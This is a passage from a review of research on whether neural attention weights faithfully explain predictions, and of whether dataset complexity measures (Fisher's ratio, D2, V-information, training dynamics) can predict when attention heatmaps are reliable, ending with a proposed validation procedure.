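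The paper checked this by hand on one representative dataset of single texts and one of text pairs, examining 100 random examples from each with the original weights and 100 with shuffled weights. The original weights generally made sense in both datasets. On single texts, however, they highlighted both positive and negative words, and most predictions stayed correct after shuffling, even though the shuffled weights were meaningless. This did not happen with text pairs. The paper concludes that attention reflects a model's reasoning in tasks with text pairs but does not explain the prediction in tasks with single texts.

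Shuffling tests cannot show that a heatmap identifies the right words, so the conclusion that attention weights are more reliable for text pairs is too strong. In Jain and Wallace's experiments, attention correlated with gradients no better on text pairs than on single texts. Shuffling results also vary across text-pair tasks, and Mohankumar and colleagues found that shuffling had little effect in some of them.

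The case for text generation is stronger, because translation models, unlike many classifiers, depend on their learned attention weights. But the datasets in all these comparisons differ in length, vocabulary and number of possible answers as well as in the kind of task. The gating argument gives a reason to expect attention weights to matter more when the query changes, but not to expect the encoder to keep each word's information at that word's position.

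### One decisive word or a whole phrase

Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, applied the same method to two datasets and got opposite results. Their model, an LSTM with attention, reads a sentence with two marked items and predicts the relation between them. In the GFBF dataset, the relation is whether one person or event helps or harms another, and in MPQA it is whether someone's attitude to something is positive, negative or neutral. They trained the attention on words that annotators had identified as reasons.

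To test faithfulness, they masked each word in turn and identified the one whose masking lowered the model's confidence most. They then measured the total attention on words that received more attention than that word, which they call mass-needed. Mass-needed is 0 if the most influential word also has the most attention. The GFBF figures are for sentences the model classified correctly.

| Dataset and training | Mass-needed |
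|---|---|
| GFBF, no marked words | 0.78 |
| GFBF, 100 examples with marked words | 0.12 |
| GFBF, all marked words | 0.10 |
| MPQA, all marked words | 0.688 |

On GFBF, 100 marked examples were almost as good as the full set. On MPQA, trained attention was plausible but not faithful. It did worse than the 0.5 that Zhong and colleagues expect from a random baseline, yet in about 700 evaluations, people judged the trained heatmaps sensible 93.3% of the time, compared with 87.9% for untrained ones, and preferred the trained heatmap about twice as often.

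Whether a score of 0.688 is worse than random depends on the baseline. The random baseline is 0.5 if attention is spread evenly and ties are broken at random, but it can be higher when attention is concentrated. If one of ten words has 91% of the attention and the others have 1% each, a word chosen at random has an average mass-needed of about 0.82, so 0.688 could be better than chance. The contrast with GFBF holds regardless, because 0.10 is a good result on any baseline.

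Zhong and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the length of the marked phrases, which average fewer than two words on GFBF and more than four on MPQA. Training spreads the target attention evenly over a phrase such as "dissatisfaction over", although the model may need only the first word. The examples suggest that the kind of phrase matters too. GFBF phrases are often single verbs such as "worsen" or "diminish", while MPQA has phrases such as "has no greater desire than" and "didn't particularly want", whose meaning depends on several words together. In those phrases, no single word is the obvious place for a large weight, and masking one word at a time may not identify the evidence correctly either.

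This comparison covers only two datasets, and they differ in more than phrase length. MPQA has three labels instead of two, and the trained model was much less accurate on it (68.7%, compared with 88.7% on GFBF). Phrase length is a reasonable explanation, but confirming it would require an experiment that changed only phrase length.

### Noisy, redundant and hard-to-separate features

Researchers can control the features of a synthetic table much more easily than the words of a text. Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, did this for TabPFN, a transformer that its developers trained in advance on a large number of synthetic tables. It classifies the rows of a new table in a single pass, without further training. Hu and Ghelichi generated two-class tables in which only two features determined the label, and changed one property at a time:

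- They increased the total number of features from 4 to 512 by adding random ones. The two informative features remained the two with the most attention.
- They increased the number of rows from 1,500 to 12,000. The informative features stayed at the top.
- They flipped up to 35% of the labels at random. The informative features still ranked highest.
- In tables with 512 features, they replaced up to 128 of the random ones with nonlinear transformations of the informative features. Attention shifted towards these correlated features, and an original informative feature sometimes fell out of the top two.

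The model's ability to rank the two classes stayed high throughout, so a user could not distinguish irrelevant features from correlated ones by checking performance alone. A correlated feature provides a consistent signal that the model can use in place of the original feature, whereas random features and random label errors do not.

The weights may still be faithful when the original features receive less attention, because the model may have used the correlated features. With eight correlated features, SHAP also gave those features more importance and ranked one of the informative features outside the top two. Even faithful weights would mislead an analyst who wanted to know which variables had produced the labels. Hu and Ghelichi did not delete features to test which ones the predictions depended on, and their tables may resemble the synthetic ones on which TabPFN was trained.

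Real tables often contain the same information twice. In *A Neural Network Alternative to Tree-based Models*, Raieli, Jeanray and colleagues (2024) ranked the features of a census dataset used to predict income. One column gives a person's education as a category and another gives it as a number. Their network, sTabNet, ranked the number 7th and the category 13th out of 14 features by attention. Five other importance measures also ranked the number far above the category. A reader who saw only the category's low rank could wrongly conclude that education hardly matters.

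Raieli and colleagues tested attention more systematically on synthetic tables with six classes, 10 informative features and 90 features of pure noise. They varied how far apart the classes were, from 0.1 (almost inseparable) to 1 (easy). They also varied the number of noise features, not the number of correlated copies, although they describe the design as controlling redundancy. The experiment therefore supports Hu and Ghelichi's finding about irrelevant features but adds little about redundant ones. As the number of noise features grew, the gap in attention between informative and noise features stayed about the same, while the importance scores of XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, fell.

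Class separation had a clearer effect. When the classes were almost inseparable, XGBoost was close to guessing, and neither its own importance scores nor SHAP distinguished the informative features well from the noise. sTabNet lost less accuracy, and its attention distinguished the informative features more clearly. Raieli and colleagues conclude that attention is a better guide to importance than SHAP, but they calculated SHAP for XGBoost and took attention from sTabNet, so the difference may come from the models rather than the explanations. A model that is nearly guessing has hardly learned to use the informative features, so an explanation of it should not single them out.

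They also removed features in order of attention, and accuracy dropped sharply when the most attended ones were gone. Since they retrained the network after each removal, the drop shows that these features were useful for the task, but it is weaker evidence that the original network depended on them.

On the hardest tables, sTabNet's attention weights separated informative features from noise features poorly. Training the model for 500 passes through the data instead of 200 improved its accuracy and widened the gap between the two groups' weights. A small gap on a difficult dataset may therefore mean only that the model needs more training.

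## Measuring dataset complexity to predict when attention can be trusted

If attention weights are more reliable on some datasets than on others, developers would want to know which kind they have before training a model and showing people its heatmaps. They cannot use AtteFa for this, because it scores a trained model and its dataset together. Researchers have proposed general measures of dataset complexity, which is how hard it is to tell the classes apart using the inputs, including how many features a model has to combine. They designed most of these measures to predict accuracy or describe classification problems, not to judge explanations. Some may still help predict when attention is reliable, but there is little direct evidence.

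### How well single features separate the classes

In 2002, Tin Kam Ho and Mitra Basu published a widely used set of complexity measures for tables of numbers. One of them, Fisher's ratio, compares the distance between two classes on a feature $f$ with the spread within each class:

$$r_f = \frac{(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the feature's means in the two classes, and $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are its variances. The ratio for the whole dataset is the highest ratio of any feature. Ana Lorena and colleagues later turned it into an overlap score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises with complexity:

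$$F = \frac{1}{1 + \max_f r_f}$$

Suppose hospital records mention a drug twice on average for patients without a condition and five times for patients with it, with a variance of 1 in both groups. Fisher's ratio is 9/2, or 4.5, and the overlap score is 1/(1 + 4.5), or about 0.18. If the counts are roughly normally distributed, a cut-off at 3.5 mentions classifies 93% of patients correctly. Ranking single words makes sense for this dataset because one word provides most of the evidence. Unless other words provide the same information, an accurate model must have used that word, and a faithful heatmap should highlight it.

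In an exclusive-or dataset, the label depends on whether exactly one of two conditions holds. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of four reviews: the positive "good" and "not bad", and the negative "bad" and "not good". A review is negative if it contains exactly one of the words "not" and "bad". Each word appears in half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, so the class means are equal, every ratio is 0 and the overlap score is 1.

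A ranking of single words does not show how words combine, which is the important part of such a dataset. In "not bad", both words are necessary, so ranking one above the other is arbitrary. Weights of 0.5 each would identify the right words but would not show that "bad" counts in the review's favour only because "not" comes before it.

The small classifier can't learn this dataset unless its encoder mixes the words. Without mixing, each word has a fixed contribution $s$, and the output is a weighted average of these contributions. If positive outputs stand for positive reviews, $s_{\text{good}}$ must be positive and $s_{\text{bad}}$ negative. The average for "not good" can then be negative only if $s_{\text{not}}$ is negative, while the average for "not bad" can be positive only if $s_{\text{not}}$ is positive. No attention weights satisfy both conditions. An accurate model needs either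 a more elaborate output layer or an encoder that moves information between positions, and this mixing makes heatmaps of words less reliable. This is a reason to link complexity to unreliable heatmaps, but it concerns how features combine rather than difficulty in general.

The overlap score works poorly for text, however, because it depends only on the best single feature. Suppose every record of a diabetic patient contains the name of one of 20 drugs, each drug appears in 5% of those records, and none appears in any other record. Every positive record then contains one decisive word, which is ideal for a heatmap. But each drug has a ratio of only 0.05²/0.0475, or about 0.05, so the overlap score is 0.95, almost as high as in the exclusive-or dataset. The score can also be the same for a dataset with one informative word per text and a dataset with fifty, although frequent informative words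 make attention easier to replace.

Haab and colleagues' experiments on unordered sets allow a rough check of the overlap score against attention itself. If the presence of each key group is treated as a feature, and the possible combinations within each class are equally common, the score is 0 for the simple task, 1/3 for AND and 1 for XOR. A higher score should mean less reliable attention, but attention did better on XOR than on AND with all three kinds of element, and slightly better on XOR than on the simple task with digits and cells. Their encoder did not mix elements, so the later layers presumably combined the evidence. An exclusive-or label may therefore be harmful mainly when the architecture forces the encoder to combine the evidence.

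Other complexity measures can rank the same dataset differently. A common one links all the data points into a minimum spanning tree, the network with the shortest total length that connects them, and counts the links between points of different classes. Suppose an exclusive-or dataset has 400 points in four tight clusters at the corners of a square, with opposite corners in the same class. Only 3 of the tree's 399 links join different classes, so the dataset is very easy by this measure, even though its overlap score is the highest possible. Both results are correct, because a model that compares whole examples can separate the classes easily, while a model that uses one feature at a time can't separate them at all.

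### Predicting difficulty from word counts

Complexity measures for tabular data do not transfer easily to text, because the words first have to be turned into numbers. Collins, Rozanov and Zhang (2018), in *Evolutionary Data Measures*, looked for a measure that needs only counts of words and labels. They collected 27 text classification datasets and combined them to make 51 more. They trained 12 kinds of model on each, from logistic regression to LSTMs, and calculated 48 statistics per dataset. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best candidates, then searched for the set of statistics whose unweighted sum best predicted the models' F1 scores.

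The measure they analysed most closely, D2, adds up five statistics:

- the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words;
- class imbalance, $\sum_c |1/C - n_c/N|$, where $C$ is the number of classes and $n_c$ of the $N$ examples belong to class $c$;
- class diversity, $-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$, where $p_c$ is the share of examples in class $c$;
- the greatest similarity between the word frequencies of any two classes;
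- the mutual information between the most frequent words of different classes.

D2 had a correlation of −0.88 with F1 across the 78 datasets, so models tended to do worse where D2 was high. Its average correlation with published results on eight large datasets was −0.86. The second test is not fully independent of the first, because both collections include AG News and versions of DBpedia and Yelp reviews.

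Collins and colleagues acknowledge that D2 is imprecise. It rates Yahoo Answers as slightly harder than the five-star version of Yelp (4.51 against 4.42), although models score 13 points higher on Yahoo Answers. When a dataset has more than about 25 balanced classes, class diversity far outweighs the other terms. They suggest that D2 may be better for sorting datasets into broad levels of difficulty than for giving each an exact value.

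Some terms in D2 have little to do with whether attention is reliable. In the Diabetes dataset, 17% of the training examples are positive. Compared with a balanced dataset, this raises the imbalance term by 0.66 and lowers the diversity term by 0.24. The net increase of 0.42 is about a third of D2's range across the eight large datasets. But moving the attention weights changed predictions most for the positive class in Diabetes, and a count of labels can't be used to tell whether that class's records contain decisive words.

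The similarity term is more relevant. In the exclusive-or reviews, "not", "good" and "bad" appear equally often in both classes, so the similarity is at its maximum. The individual terms can also help diagnose a dataset. SST had unusually high values for both similarity and mutual information, so Collins and colleagues read 100 of the reviews that a model had misclassified. Of these, 48 contained strong positive and negative features, 22 were sarcastic and 8 had the wrong label. For the 48 with mixed features, a heatmap of raw attention would not show which words support which label.

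The difficulty of the language mattered little, since leaving out all statistics about readability and variety of wording weakened the average correlation by only about 1%. A measure of text complexity can therefore differ a lot from a measure of how hard the text is to classify. *Quantifying Meaning with SCAPE-T* (2026) estimates the semantic complexity of text from a transformer's attention, so using such a measure to decide whether attention is reliable would be circular. The paper treats attention as a diagnostic measure of how the model integrates meaning, not as a causal explanation of predictions.

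### Difficulty for a particular model

The exclusive-or dataset is impossible for one model and easy for another, so it may be better to define difficulty relative to a family of models. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* does this by measuring how much information about the label a family $V$ can extract from the input. The more usable information a dataset contains, the easier it is for that family. The measure also has a version for single examples, pointwise V-information (PVI):

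$$\mathrm{PVI}(x \to y) = -\log_2 g_{\varnothing}(y) + \log_2 g_x(y)$$

Here $g_x(y)$ is the probability that a trained model gives to the correct label $y$ when given the text $x$, and $g_{\varnothing}(y)$ is the probability from a model given no text. With two balanced classes, the model without text gives each label a probability of 0.5. If a review raises the probability of the correct label to 0.9, the PVI is 1 − 0.15, or 0.85 bits. If it lowers the probability to 0.2, the PVI is −1.32 bits, which means the text moved the model toward the wrong label. The average PVI over a dataset is the dataset's usable information.

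Comparing the figures for two model families would reveal more about attention than either figure alone. The exclusive-or reviews contain no usable information for a model that only adds up separate words, but one bit for a model that can combine them. That gap measures how much the label depends on combinations of words. The gap between families with learned and uniform attention weights would measure how much learned attention helps on the dataset. Wiegreffe and Pinter make much the same comparison with their uniform baseline, using F1. Neither gap would show that a particular model's weights are faithful, and measuring either requires training at least two models.

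Another approach follows each example through training. Swayamdipta and colleagues introduced it in 2020 as dataset cartography. If $p_{i,k}$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label of example $i$ after the $k$-th of $K$ passes through the data, then the example's confidence and variability are

$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{i,k}, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_{i,k} - \mu_i)^2}$$

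Easy-to-learn examples have high confidence and low variability. Hard-to-learn examples have low values of both, and ambiguous examples have high variability. For instance, an example with probabilities of 0.3, 0.7, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 has a confidence of 0.5 and a variability of 0.14, so the model's prediction keeps changing during training. These categories can separate texts within one dataset, but a developer learns them only after training the model.

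Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025) compared several measures of how hard an example is, including annotator disagreement, training dynamics and model confidence, using 29 models and three datasets. The measures were correlated, but not linearly or monotonically, so which of two examples is harder may depend on the measure used.

### Do explanations get worse as the data get harder?

Most research on this question has examined post-hoc methods, not attention. In *Does Dataset Complexity Matters for Model Explainers?*, Ribeiro, Silva and colleagues (2021) compared six tools, including SHAP, that rank a table's features by their importance to a model. They used random forests and gradient boosting, both of which combine many decision trees, on 41 two-class datasets. They grouped the datasets by 15 properties, such as number of rows, number of features and class balance, and dropped one group of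 only three datasets.

In the 21 datasets that Ribeiro and colleagues describe as more complex, the tools' rankings mostly had low or negligible correlations with each other. In the 17 simpler ones, the correlations varied widely and many were high. They conclude that complex datasets lead to diverging explanations.

This conclusion has two problems. First, the simpler group also had strong negative correlations, which indicate disagreement. Some spread is inevitable when datasets have few features, since the Spearman correlation between two rankings of three features can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1. Second, the published lists of datasets seem to contradict the description of the groups. Ribeiro and colleagues associate the complex group with above-average numbers of features, but that group includes Haberman and Banknote, which have three and four. The simple group includes Spambase and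 Sonar, which have 57 and 60. If they swapped the labels, their result would be reversed.

Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, measured faithfulness more directly. They tested LIME, Kernel SHAP (a version of SHAP that works with any model) and feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time, on 32 tabular datasets. They concluded that dataset complexity and the distribution of features seemed to be the main influences on the quality of explanations, but the only measure of complexity they tested was the number of features. Explanations tended to be less faithful and less stable on tables with more features, though the correlations were weak to moderate.

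Their strongest correlation, 0.71, was between the number of features and the complexity of the explanation, which they measured by its entropy. Entropy is highest when an explanation spreads importance evenly, and its maximum is the natural logarithm of the number of features, which is 1.4 for their smallest table, with 4 features, and 7.5 for their largest, with 1,776. Much of the correlation may therefore follow from the definition of entropy, and it doesn't show that explanations were less accurate for tables with more features.

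The choice of method made a larger difference. On a faithfulness scale from −1 to 1, feature ablation averaged between 0.79 and 0.99 across groups of models with different accuracy, while LIME ranged from −0.10 to 0.50. Pereira and colleagues note that feature ablation has an advantage because the faithfulness test perturbs features in a similar way.

Jukić and colleagues got a less expected result when they sorted texts by training dynamics. They counted a text as easy if the model classified it correctly after each of the five passes through the data, ambiguous if it did so after two or three, and hard if it never did. They measured how well DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients, Deep-SHAP and Grad-SHAP agreed on each text. The table gives average Pearson correlations, first with ordinary training and then with Tutek and Šnajder's tying penalty. SUBJ separates subjective from objective sentences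 about films, and TREC questions about people from questions about other things.

| Dataset | Easy | Ambiguous | Hard | Easy, tying | Ambiguous, tying | Hard, tying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| SST | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| TREC | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| IMDB | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.51 |

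The methods agreed most on ambiguous texts in every row. Jukić and colleagues suggest that easy texts contain so much evidence for the correct label that small changes hardly affect the prediction, which leaves gradient-based methods with little signal. In the ordinary models, gradients were indeed smaller for texts with high confidence. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the methods still agreed better on ambiguous texts than on easy ones after tying had almost removed the relationship between gradients and difficulty, with correlations of at most 0.06.

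Attention is also easier to replace when informative words are common, so it might be less reliable on an easy dataset than on a moderately difficult one. This would fit the results on AG News and 20 Newsgroups, where models score highly and hardly need learned attention. But Jukić and colleagues did not test attention in this comparison, so the connection is an inference.

Their table also shows the limits of any measure based on data alone. In three of the four datasets, the methods agreed more on easy texts in the model trained with tying than on ambiguous texts in the ordinary model. Both models used the same texts and differed only in their training.

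### Tests that fail on complex data

Complexity can also affect the tests used to evaluate explanations. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested ten post-hoc explanation methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on image, text and security tasks. The image datasets increase in complexity from MNIST (handwritten digits) to CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). Ordinary deletion tests distinguished good methods from bad ones on MNIST. On the other two datasets, for most methods, deleting the pixels the method selected lowered the model's confidence less than deleting random pixels.

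He and colleagues call this random dominance and attribute it to abnormal inputs. On CIFAR-10, a detector flagged 10% of the original images as unlike the training data, compared with 64% after deletion. A researcher who used only deletion tests could therefore wrongly blame the explanations when the test fails on complex data.

They designed three alternatives that compare trends:

- In the first test, they continue training a model on images with a planted white square, which signals a certain label. As the model learns to respond to the square, the explanation should increasingly highlight it.
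- In the second, they add a growing part of the square to an image and check whether the explanation covers more of it as the model's confidence in the planted label rises.
- In the third, they plant nothing. They check whether the explanation changes a lot while the model's loss is changing quickly and settles down when the loss does.

The score for each test is the Pearson correlation between the two trends. Integrated Gradients did well on all three image datasets, although its average fell from 0.82 on MNIST to 0.62 on CIFAR-10. LIME and Kernel SHAP became less faithful as the data became more complex, while the plain gradient did better on Tiny ImageNet than on the simpler datasets. Because complexity affected the methods in different directions, it is risky to predict from these results how attention will behave.

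The scores use Pearson's correlation, which does not measure the size of a trend, so an explanation whose coverage of the square rises from 1% to 5% can score as well as one that rises from 10% to 90%. He and colleagues conclude that data complexity matters more than model complexity, but they did not vary the two under equal conditions. The four networks they compared on CIFAR-10 all had an accuracy of about 95%, while accuracy across the three datasets fell from 98% to 65.5%. Some of the apparent effect of data complexity may therefore come from the models' mistakes.

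Evidence about attention itself comes from narrower experiments. *Learning What Matters* (2026) used a task in which a text assigns several values to the same key and only the last one is correct. In every example, the blocks of text that received most of the attention included at least one outdated value. Covering 90% of the attention took 13 to 15 of the 32 blocks, but the evidence the answer depended on filled only about 1.5 blocks on average. According to the paper, attention retrieves everything that matches the key, and later layers determine which value is current. Word counts would not reveal this difficulty, because the outdated records look like the current one.

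*Focusing by Contrastive Attention* (2025) found that a vision-language model's attention narrowed to the relevant region in simple scenes but stayed spread out in scenes with rich textures and colours. This links complexity to how widely attention spreads, not to how faithful it is. If a model uses the whole image, widely spread weights may correctly reflect that.

### Why agreement cannot replace faithfulness

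Two of these studies, by Ribeiro and colleagues and Jukić and colleagues, measured agreement between explanation methods. Agreement is easy to compute and needs no planted evidence, but it does not establish faithfulness, because several methods can share the same error. For example, if they all replace a deleted word with the same placeholder, and the placeholder itself distorts the model's prediction, they may all highlight the same irrelevant word.

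Faithful methods can also disagree when they measure different things, as LIME and deletion do. These disagreements are more common in datasets with many redundant features, so agreement may fall as complexity rises even if every method measures accurately.

Agreement also depends on the number of features. If two methods each choose two features at random, they share half of their choices on average in a table with 4 features, but only about 3% in a table with 60. A comparison of simple and complex datasets has to correct for this, or it will show more agreement on small tables regardless of the methods used.

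Jukić and colleagues acknowledge that judging explanation methods by their agreement assumes most of the methods are close to the truth, which the researchers cannot verify. They still think agreement adds credibility alongside other tests. That seems reasonable for a single prediction, where disagreement is a useful warning. But agreement is not enough to validate a complexity measure, because the measure might predict only how similar the explanation methods are.

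### How to validate a complexity measure

A convincing test would use the complexity measure to make predictions about attention and then check them with separate tests of faithfulness. It would need five steps:

1. Compute the measure from the training data before training the model. The overlap score and D2 meet this condition. Usable information requires at least a small preliminary model, and training dynamics require a full training run.
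2. Train the same architecture on many datasets, with several runs on each. Some of the datasets should be synthetic, so that one property can change while the others stay fixed.
3. Test the attention weights with planted evidence, and with deletion only in models that have learned to handle missing words. Report the results for each class as well as the average.
4. Compare models of similar accuracy, or correct for differences in accuracy.
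5. Fix the formula and any cut-off, and then predict the results on datasets that played no part in choosing them.

The architecture has to stay fixed because it can matter more than the data. In Jain and Wallace's experiments, the averaging encoder's lowest average correlation between attention and gradients (0.48, on the CNN news dataset) was higher than the BiLSTM's highest (0.47, on Diabetes). Part of the difference between the encoders follows from the arithmetic of the averaging encoder, but anyone who mixed the two in one study could easily mistake it for an effect of the datasets. For the same reason, a complexity measure that works for BiLSTMs would need to be retested before anyone used it for transformers.

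Accuracy is harder to control for, because most complexity measures are designed to predict it. A correlation of −0.88 means that D2 and F1 share about 78% of their variance. If attention were less faithful on datasets with a high D2, that might be because there is less to explain in an inaccurate model. A useful measure should therefore predict faithfulness better than accuracy, text length and the number of classes do together. Accuracy is known only after training, but a developer with heatmaps to show has already trained the model and can easily use accuracy instead.

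The number of datasets matters too. With Jain and Wallace's twelve, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be significant at the usual 5% level, while with 78, about 0.22 is enough. Searching through many candidate measures makes a small collection even less informative. If a researcher tried 48 unrelated statistics, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 91%, so the final predictions have to be about new datasets.

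The results should also report the two kinds of error separately. If the measure wrongly flags a dataset as unsuitable, the developer loses a convenient explanation and has to use another method. If it wrongly marks a dataset as suitable, a doctor or a loan applicant may receive a misleading heatmap that seems guaranteed to be accurate.
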